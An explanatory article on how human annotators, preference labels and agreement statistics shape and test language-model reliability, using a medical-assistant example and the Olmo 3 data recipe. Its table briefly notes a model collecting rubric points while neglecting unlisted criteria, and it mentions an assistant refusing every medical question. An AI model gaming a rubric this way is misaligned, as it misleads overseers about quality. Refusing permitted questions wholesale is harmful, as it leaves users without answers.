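# Human labelling, validation and feedback in keeping AI model outputs reliable

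## Where human judgment enters the life of an AI model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment (a "token") is, given the text so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the parameters by training the model rather than by hand. They repeatedly run it on examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the difference.

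AI models depend on human judgment because somebody has to decide which output is wanted. Annotators are people who are paid or asked to make such decisions. Each decision they record is a label, which may be a category, a score or a choice between two answers. An item's ground truth is the answer that developers take as correct. Developers use some labels for training and others for testing, and a mistake causes different problems in each.

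### The stages of development

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers patients' medical questions, and a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. The correct answer is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and the patient should speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. The resulting base model contains a good deal of information about warfarin, but it only continues text. Given the patient's question, it may well produce another patient's question, because one question often follows another on a forum page.

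Developers fine-tune the base model to answer users by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt (the text a user types) with a good answer for the model to imitate. Another kind of fine-tuning uses preference comparisons, which are labels that record which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments to predict the score a person would give. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scorer can also be an automatic check, such as a program that compares the answer with a known one, or a language model that grades in place of a person, called an AI judge. Developers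 call all training after the base model "post-training".

Evaluation means running the model on questions whose answers people already have. It happens during development as well as at the end, since developers use the scores to choose between versions. Deployment is the release to users. Developers then use complaints and reviewed conversations in the next round of training.

### What reliability means

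An assistant is reliable to the extent that its answers are correct, stay correct when the question is reworded, and come with a warning when the model lacks the information to answer. These three properties need to be measured separately because a model can have one without the others.

A model can be inconsistent without losing accuracy overall, or consistently wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports tests of four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions produced no detectable change in accuracy for any of them, yet between 8% and 23% of the individual answers changed. This can happen because answers that change from right to wrong offset those that change the other way. Average accuracy does not show these changes, but they matter to a patient, who gets only one of the answers. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency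 of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Google's small model Gemma 2 on 200 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in five prompt styles. On 77 of them, the model chose the same wrong option all five times. Anyone who took repetition as a sign of confidence would have trusted these wrong answers more than answers that varied.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Wallace (2026) gave models the same expert-selected documents and varied only whether the patient's question had a positive or negative slant and whether its language was technical or plain. The phrasing systematically influenced the answers, so good sources alone do not guarantee consistency.

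*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers a simple measure of consistency over repeated runs. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and the scores are averaged over tasks. With ten runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed, 0.64 if nine succeed, and 0 if five succeed. A task also scores 1 if all ten runs fail. The measure is designed to leave out correctness, so it means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

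An assistant's warning that an answer may be wrong depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how reliably right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. An assistant that attached "80% sure" to every answer, and was right four times in five, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a patient could not tell which answers to check.

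*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines reliability more broadly, counting safety among its six dimensions, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. This can make sense for a system that acts in the world, where a few failures are catastrophic. For a system that answers questions, keeping the two separate is clearer, because safety concerns harm and reliability concerns whether the answer can be trusted. An assistant that refused every medical question would do little direct harm but would be useless as a source of answers. One that gave accurate instructions for a poisoning would be correct but dangerous. User satisfaction is also distinct from reliability, since the patient on warfarin may be delighted with the wrong answer that ibuprofen is fine.

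### What people do at each stage

The table shows how work on the medical assistant is typically divided, from raw text to daily use. A company may skip a stage or automate it.

| Stage | Human task | Who does it | What goes wrong if it is done badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Set the rules for which pages to keep; label sample pages as sound or unsound so that a program can sort the rest | The developer's staff, general annotators | Pages that call the drug combination harmless stay in, or the filter throws out dry but accurate pharmacology |
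| Supervised fine-tuning | Write model answers to patients' questions | Pharmacists, doctors, trained writers | The model imitates the writer's omissions in fluent prose |
| Preference comparison | Read two answers and mark the better one | Contractors, or clinicians where the difference is technical | Annotators pick the warmer or longer answer, and training favours tone over accuracy |
| Reinforcement learning | Write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "names the bleeding risk" | Clinicians together with the developer's staff | The model collects points for what is on the list and neglects what is missing from it |
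| Evaluation | Write test questions, reworded versions and the correct answers | Specialists, examiners | A wrong answer key marks good answers down and lets bad ones through |
| Deployment: review | Read a sample of live answers, or approve each one before the patient sees it | Nurses, pharmacists, moderators | Reviewers accept the machine's suggestion against the evidence (automation bias) |
| Deployment: error reports | Report wrong answers and trace their cause | Patients, clinicians, support staff | Errors that nobody reports return in the next version |

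The rows in the table are less independent than they look. Suppose the clinicians who write the rubric forget about kidney disease, which also makes ibuprofen risky, and then write the test too. The model learns to leave out kidney disease, but it still scores very well because the test doesn't cover it. A test catches the faults of training only where its ground truth comes from other people or from what later happened to patients.

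### From crowdworkers to credentialed experts

The people in the third column have changed over two decades. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton presented in 2009, depended on workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They confirmed whether a picture showed, for example, a given breed of dog, which required many workers but little training. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which roughly 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. Since 2024 demand has moved towards people with credentials, including doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians, because once a model's ordinary answers are good, a layperson can no longer see what is wrong with the remaining bad ones.

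### Who and what made the data for Olmo 3

Most leading developers disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how much of a current training recipe comes from people. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage in *Olmo 3* and release the data. Ai2 announced a later fully open release in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), but it contains only small base models, so Olmo 3 remains the more useful case for post-training.

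People wrote much of the pretraining text, though not for this purpose. About three quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens come from web pages and another 14% from academic PDFs. Hand-written rules cut 252.6 billion web documents to about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality. Its good examples were collections of explanations and chatbot conversations, some written by people and some by models, and its bad examples were a sample of general web text, so no annotator graded pages to train it. Somebody at Ai2 therefore chose to define quality as resemblance to a helpful answer, and the classifier applied that definition to billions of pages.

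A modest amount of human judgment set the policy for removing personal data from the PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both name a person and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Over several rounds, annotators worked out which types of document are meant for the public and which personal details matter. Two of Google's Gemma models then classified some 150 million documents using prompts, and rules based on the results removed 4.9% of them.

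Human answers also indirectly influence the pretraining mix. To decide how much science, code or politics to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. Those answers were established labels or text that people had written. The team used the measurements to set the final proportions, subject to limits on repeating scarce material. Errors in old answer keys could therefore, in principle, skew a new model's training data.

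After pretraining, the share of machine-made text rises steeply. In midtraining, the next phase, about 57 of the 100 billion tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic. The team assembled 2.25 million examples for supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the answers. WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of messages that people typed, account for under 4% of the examples. That figure somewhat understates the human contribution, because other collections also contain questions that people originally wrote.

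No person compared answers for the Think model's 200,000 preference pairs either. For each prompt, the team took one answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and one from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, and assumed that the large model's answer was better. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the contrast between the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the large model's answers lowered it to 64.5. The assumption is presumably right on average, but it doesn't establish which answer is better in any single pair, which is what matters for a question about warfarin.

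Reinforcement learning used 104,869 prompts. By the published counts, about 80% were mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, which programs scored by comparing the final answer with a reference, running the code against test cases, or checking that the text obeyed the prompt's constraints. Models had generated many of the test cases, and the team kept a problem only if its sample solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then discarded the tests it failed. An AI judge scored the rest, which were general chat prompts. For some of these, the judge could compare responses with examination answers that subject experts had written.

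Ai2's own staff judged outputs mostly at the end, when choosing which trained version to keep. Alongside the benchmarks, they put informal questions to each candidate, which they call "vibe tests". For the "Instruct" model, which answers directly, they filtered the preference data to discourage long answers. Scores on mathematics fell, but in the vibe tests staff almost uniformly preferred the model that gave shorter answers, and the team put usability ahead of the scores. After reinforcement learning, that model was also the stronger one, though the team could not have counted on this when it chose.

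The recipe depends on human judgment more than the counts suggest, because the models that wrote and graded the data had themselves learned from human text and labels. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* raises the possibility that a model trained on another model's outputs also copies its systematic errors, and so gives answers that are consistent but wrong. The proportions may not hold elsewhere. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy from, and has more reason to pay experts.

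More training without new labels can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an update to the model after a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The score on IFBench, which uses a program to check whether a model followed precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares open-ended chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

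## Correct labels and agreement between annotators

An item's ground truth can rest on a fact, a test or human judgment, and the assistant's reply to the patient on warfarin involves all three. Anyone can look up in a drug reference whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. A developer could test whether patients understand from the reply that they should call a pharmacist first, by asking fifty of them what they would do next. Whether the reply is too alarming is a judgment that no reference book or experiment can settle, so the agreed opinion of suitable people has to serve as the ground truth. Choosing those people therefore becomes part of defining the correct answer.

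Developers often ask people to judge things that a test could settle, because good tests take a lot of work to write. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), five professional developers each judged whether software patches were correct. Excluding "unknown" answers, they all agreed on 155 of 189 patches (82%). When they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, because a patch either fixes the fault or doesn't.

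Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people which parts of various documents should be blacked out for privacy. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the details that are sensitive in any context, such as access keys, and for 94.1% of the text that is safe to leave, but for only 47.7% of the details whose sensitivity depends on context.

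### Measuring agreement

When no outside check exists, or the check costs too much to run on every item, developers have two or more annotators label the same items independently and measure how often the labels match. Suppose annotators A and B screen the same 100 outputs of the medical assistant for unsafe advice. Each flags 10, but they have only 5 of these in common.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
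|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items, which here is (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. But 85 of the 90 matches are outputs that neither annotator flagged, and B flagged only half of the outputs that A flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two annotators would produce by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging but chose the outputs at random:

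κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, A and B would both flag an output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which means A and B achieved about 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

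Raw agreement overstates annotators' reliability whenever one label is rare. If B had passed all 100 outputs without reading them, A and B would still have matched on 90. Chance agreement would also have been 90%, so kappa would have been 0. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

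Cohen's original kappa applies to two annotators who label every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and can count some disagreements as worse than others. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the general formula, which is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

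Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. A and B gave 200 labels, 20 of them "unsafe", so this probability is 2 × (20/200) × (180/199), or about 0.181. Observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. On a five-point scale, analysts often weight a mismatch by the square of the difference, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 1 against 2.

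Kappa and alpha respond differently when annotators use a label at different rates. Suppose A flags 15 outputs and B flags only 5 of those. They still match on 90 outputs and the pool still holds 20 "unsafe" labels, so alpha stays the same. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, even though A and B now also disagree about how common unsafe advice is. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) examine this effect and recommend reporting both a kappa and a coefficient that pools the labels.

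A more serious objection to kappa is that it depends on how common each label is, even when the annotators' skill stays the same. If two annotators work independently and each correctly labels 90% of unsafe outputs and 90% of safe ones, they agree 82% of the time, whatever the mix of outputs. But their kappa is 0.64 if half the outputs are unsafe, 0.39 if 10% are, and 0.07 if 1% are. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from two datasets or to rely on a fixed scale, such as the popular one that calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

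In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked the labels that an AI model had given to steps in 25 records of AI agents doing scientific tasks. They agreed on 92.6% of judgments, but kappa was only 0.067 because they nearly always accepted the model's label. The team preferred an adjusted statistic, PABAK, which was 0.853. For a choice between two labels, PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, which amounts to assuming that chance agreement is 50%.

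The adjustment removes kappa's sensitivity to rare labels, but it also discards the information that made kappa useful. In the example above, PABAK would be 0.80 for A and B, and it would still be 0.80 if B had passed everything unread. The experts' high score supports the conclusion that they found few faults in the model's labels. But their low kappa shows that when one expert objected to a label, another objected to the same label hardly more often than expected by chance, so it is unclear whether they could reliably find the faulty ones. Publishing the full table of counts is safest, because readers can then see, for instance, that A and B agreed on only 5 of the 15 outputs that either of them flagged.

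How a study defines "consensus" also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions about research papers (92%), while alpha was 0.34. The researchers set alpha aside because one differing response had a large effect on it. But agreement between two of three experts is a weak test of consensus, because three people answering a question with only two options will always meet it.

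### From several labels to one

Developers usually want one label per item for training and testing. Majority vote picks the label that annotators gave most often. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time.

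The rule for comparing an AI's judgments with experts' labels can affect measured agreement as much as the labels themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates how each annotator errs, without knowing any of the true labels. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when the true label is "unsafe" and how often when it is "safe". The calculation goes back and forth between labels and annotators:

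1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to "unsafe" and to "safe" items. Estimate from the same guesses how common each true label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For each possible true label, step 3 multiplies that label's overall share by the probability of each annotator's answer if that label were true. Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe. Annotator A flags 80% of unsafe outputs and 1% of safe ones, while B and C each flag 60% of unsafe outputs and 20% of safe ones. If A flags an output and B and C pass it, the weight for "unsafe" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0128, and the weight for "safe" is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00576. The output is unsafe with probability 0.0128 / (0.0128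 + 0.00576), or 69%, although the majority passed it. If B and C flag an output and A passes it, the probability is only 17%.

If developers knew the annotators' true error rates, the same formula would give the best possible weighting. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid–Skene as an approximation to that optimum when ground truth is missing. Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, in which annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting each annotator's vote by overall reliability did no better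 than majority vote, because a single weight cannot represent two different error rates. Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points in a version where no annotators were adversarial and errors did not depend on the true label.

Other models change the assumptions. GLAD adds the difficulty of each item, and MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise, which helps to find people who click at random. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares both with the simpler rules. Dawid–Skene suits categories better than degrees of quality. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when true quality lies on a continuous scale, Dawid–Skene may remain less accurate than a plain average of the scores, however many items it has.

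Gold items are items with trusted answers that developers mix in with the rest to measure each annotator's accuracy directly. A handful gives only a rough estimate. An annotator who gets 18 of 20 right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

Gold items can also anchor a Dawid–Skene estimate. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labelled video clips, the team gathered five independent annotations for each gold item, fixed the gold items' labels in the calculation and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates. Anchoring matters most with only two annotators, because their disagreements alone do not show which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines two AI classifiers in this way, starting from 400 human labels.

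In adjudication, another expert settles the items on which annotators disagree, or rechecks every item. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, used 36 people with degrees in writing-related and other fields. Two of them scored each text, with a kappa of 0.71. The five who had agreed most with their colleagues then rechecked every annotation that the team planned to release. This is a reasonable way to pick careful people, but it also favours typical opinions, so an expert who noticed a fault that the others missed would have been less likely to be chosen.

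### When annotators agree and are wrong

All these methods depend on annotators making different mistakes. Suppose one item in ten is so misleading that everybody gets it wrong, and annotators are right 88.9% of the time on the rest, with independent errors. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, instead of the 89.6% it would reach if all errors were independent. Adding annotators cannot raise the figure above 90%, and if all their errors coincide, it does not improve accuracy at all.

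Suppose three annotators without medical training check 100 answers about medicines, 20 of which are dangerous. Ten of the dangerous answers contain crude errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and the other ten say that patients on warfarin can safely take ibuprofen. The annotators flag the crude errors and pass everything else. Because they agree on all 100 answers, kappa and alpha are both 1, every vote is unanimous, and Dawid–Skene estimates that none of them makes errors, even though they passed half of the dangerous answers.

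Adding a pharmacist who correctly flags all 20 wouldn't help if developers treated the pharmacist like any other annotator. Majority vote would overrule the pharmacist on the ten ibuprofen answers. Dawid–Skene, starting from that vote, would estimate that the pharmacist wrongly flags 10 of 90 safe answers. Before the pharmacist joined, adjudication limited to disagreements would also have missed these answers. Gold items would expose the problem only if somebody who knew about the interaction had written one to test for it.

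*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) models preference comparisons from several experts and learns a trust value for each, which can be negative for someone who consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the sign of every quality score and every trust value leaves the model's predicted labels unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show which version is true. The method has to assume that reliable experts outnumber those who are systematically wrong. In simulations where this held, it chose the correct version about 99% of the time.

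In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people pairs of messages to a chatbot, one written by a real user and one rewritten by an AI model, and asked which was real. The participants were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score so far below chance suggests that people could tell the two apart to some degree but shared a wrong idea of what a real message looks like, although the team took it as proof that the rewrites are indistinguishable from real messages. Majority voting would amplify such an error. If each of the seven had an independent 29% chance of being right on each pair, their majority would be right about 11% of the time.

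A label is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between annotators is useful evidence of validity because annotators who contradict each other on a factual question cannot all be right. But as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. Establishing validity therefore takes evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as a reference work, a test, a specialist or, for a medical diagnosis, what later happened to the patient.

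Low agreement can also make correct labels look wrong. Pairs of online workers reviewed the labels in *M4FC* (2025), a fact-checking dataset. Counting a label as correct only if both workers accepted it greatly overstated the errors, because workers often rejected correct labels. When the team later checked the whole test set by hand, only 0.7% of the labels were wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reports agreement and correctness separately for labels describing how a scientific citation misrepresents its source. In one part of the data, kappa was 0.763 and an expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels. In the other, kappa was 0.634, but the expert confirmed all of them. The samples of 15 and 49 citations are too small to show that correctness falls as agreement rises, but the results are a good reason to measure both.

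### How well experts agree

Replacing crowdworkers with experts removes some shared errors, such as the one about warfarin, but does not guarantee agreement. The specificity of the question seems to matter at least as much. In each of three studies, agreement between the same two people varied widely with the question. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) had two annotators label answers about capital cities and stories about bushfires without being told which version of a model had produced them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently classify how models replied when a user challenged an answer. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional support written by AI models.

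| Study | Items | Clearer question | Kappa | Harder question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Misinformation Without Triggers* | 660 answers, 240 stories | Which capital does the answer give? | 0.99 | Is the story responsive? | 0.12 |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 100 replies | Does the model apologise? | 0.91 | What support does it offer for its claim? | 0.52 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 60 items | How far does it soothe? | 0.80 | How far does it endorse? | 0.40 |

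Rare labels cannot explain all of this, because raw agreement also fell in the first two studies, from 99% to 53% and from 97% to 70%. The team behind the bushfire stories sensibly responded by reporting no result that relied on the "responsive" label. The last figure in the table is based on 60 items and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

Experts may still disagree after working together to align their scoring. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of this calibration, their agreement (kappa) was still between 0.45 and 0.64.

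The widest contrast comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists independently scored 360 responses from four AI models to invented users in distress, using a calibrated rubric with eight factors, each on a five-point scale. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below 0.40, a common minimum. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. On one factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance. Some scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points, and through interviews the team traced the differences to conflicting views of good care rather than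 carelessness.

Clinicians working with *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots handle mental health conversations, reached an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. They too had calibrated their scoring, but their rubric had narrower questions, answered in a fixed sequence. Its designers credit these changes with raising the agreement between clinicians and AI judges. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians rated whole simulated conversations and the studies used different statistics. Still, narrower questions probably account for part of the gap, because they make it easier for clinicians to give the same answer. Agreement of 0.77 does not establish that the answers are valid, meaning that they still capture what makes a response safe.

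## Why annotators disagree and what to do about it

The psychiatrists who scored AI replies to users in distress disagreed because they held conflicting views of good care, and more practice with the rubric would probably not have reconciled them. Annotators can also disagree because one of them is tired. Agreement statistics such as kappa can be equally low in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence of the cause before deciding whether to replace annotators, rewrite the instructions or keep the conflicting labels.

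### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose three annotators rate the medical assistant's reply to the patient on warfarin for helpfulness, from 0 to 100, and give it 30, 60 and 90.

Carelessness is one explanation, since the annotator who gave 30 may have read only the first line. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees tended to blame such errors more on fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's mood from a few keywords, than on cheating.

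The instruction may also be unclear. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean reassuring, they can give different scores even when both read carefully. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators may label Berlin as a place or as an organisation, unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. Sometimes the item lacks necessary information that better instructions cannot supply. For example, whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it.

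An annotator may also have had no view on how much an assistant should say about bleeding until asked. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies two ideas from the behavioural sciences to such ratings. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers because a researcher asked. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. A constructed preference is a judgment a person forms while answering, from whatever the wording or context brings to mind. It reflects something the person cares about, but different wording might have produced a different judgment.

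Finally, the annotators may hold different values. One may think an assistant should send every patient to a doctor, while another thinks adults should get the facts and decide for themselves. Each would give the same scores again if they repeated the task next month.

| Source | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator gets obvious items wrong and changes scores when items come round again | Retrain the annotator, allow more time, or drop the labels |
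| Unclear instruction | Each annotator's scores are stable, but interviews reveal different readings of the question | Rewrite the instruction, add examples, or split the question |
| Judgment made up on the spot | Attentive annotators change their scores with the wording, the order or the day | Ask about specific qualities, offer "cannot judge", and leave out items that nobody has views on |
| Difference of values | Scores stay stable under any wording, and annotators who read the question alike still differ | Keep the separate labels, or have somebody accountable set a policy |

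### Telling the sources apart

The simplest test is to show an annotator the same item again, which *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends as a routine check. Harvey and colleagues cite a review in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported doing this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, until everyone has seen 15–20 repeats. Those repeats are enough to spot someone who clicks at random but, like a handful of gold items, too few to rank careful annotators.

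Repeats have a blind spot. Somebody who always reads "helpful" as "reassuring" will pass every one of them while measuring the wrong thing.

Rewording a question shows whether annotators respond to its substance. Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it. The layout of the task matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators who answered two questions on one screen found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. With one of the question orders tested, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. The equivalent test for preference comparisons is to swap the two answers. If the annotator still picks the answer on the left after the swap, the label contains no information about the answers.

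Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal mistakes and different readings of the text that the labels don't show. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether the first sentence supports the second in 500 pairs, and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then assessed the explanations, including their own. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reasoning has very probably made a mistake, and the team found that such errors were often mixed in with legitimate differences. Researchers' guesses about the reasons are less reliable. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared the reasons that annotators gave with those that linguists had assigned, and agreement (alpha) was only 0.30. In about 13% of that dataset, annotators chose the same label after understanding the text differently, so a task can be unclear even when annotators agree.

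Misdiagnosing why annotators disagree can be unfair to them as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although widespread disagreement more often means that the task is flawed. A remedy can also raise agreement while making the labels less valid. One of their interviewees studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team agreed more often once they labelled whole exchanges instead of sentences, but a remark that a lawyer made five times then counted only once.

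### How stable are ratings of AI outputs?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversies, and scored the answers of several models. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, by asking 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The team had a model write versions of each request, from benign to plainly harmful, and mostly chose borderline ones.

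Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

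These rates are hard to interpret. The 56.4% for PRISM seems to come from a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, in which the overall rate was 54.9%. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 shared both prompt and answer, and people can reasonably score different answers differently. Similarly, more than half of the inconsistent pairs in PluriHarms came from prompts that the team itself judged to differ in harm.

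Annotators sometimes disagree with themselves. In 44 cases in the PRISM dataset, the same person rated the same model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

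The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts (such as a high score for an answer that merely repeated the prompt) and 1 as a real but unsettled view. The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer the causes from the content. They classed a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference anyone might have about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content ended up in that category. The 44 cases also exclude people who scored a repeated item consistently, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

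In PluriHarms, the best test of whether people score consistently is three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent. Within these pairs, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators judge harm more mildly. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and inconsistency correlated with harm ratings at −0.65. If this is right, weighting all annotators' ratings equally makes the verdicts too lenient.

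But this analysis measures inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across a random selection of prompts. PluriHarms prompts on one theme differ in harmfulness by design, so an annotator who notices the differences will give varied ratings, while one who gives 90 to anything involving children will look consistent. The correlation may therefore mean only that people who react to the topic give higher scores.

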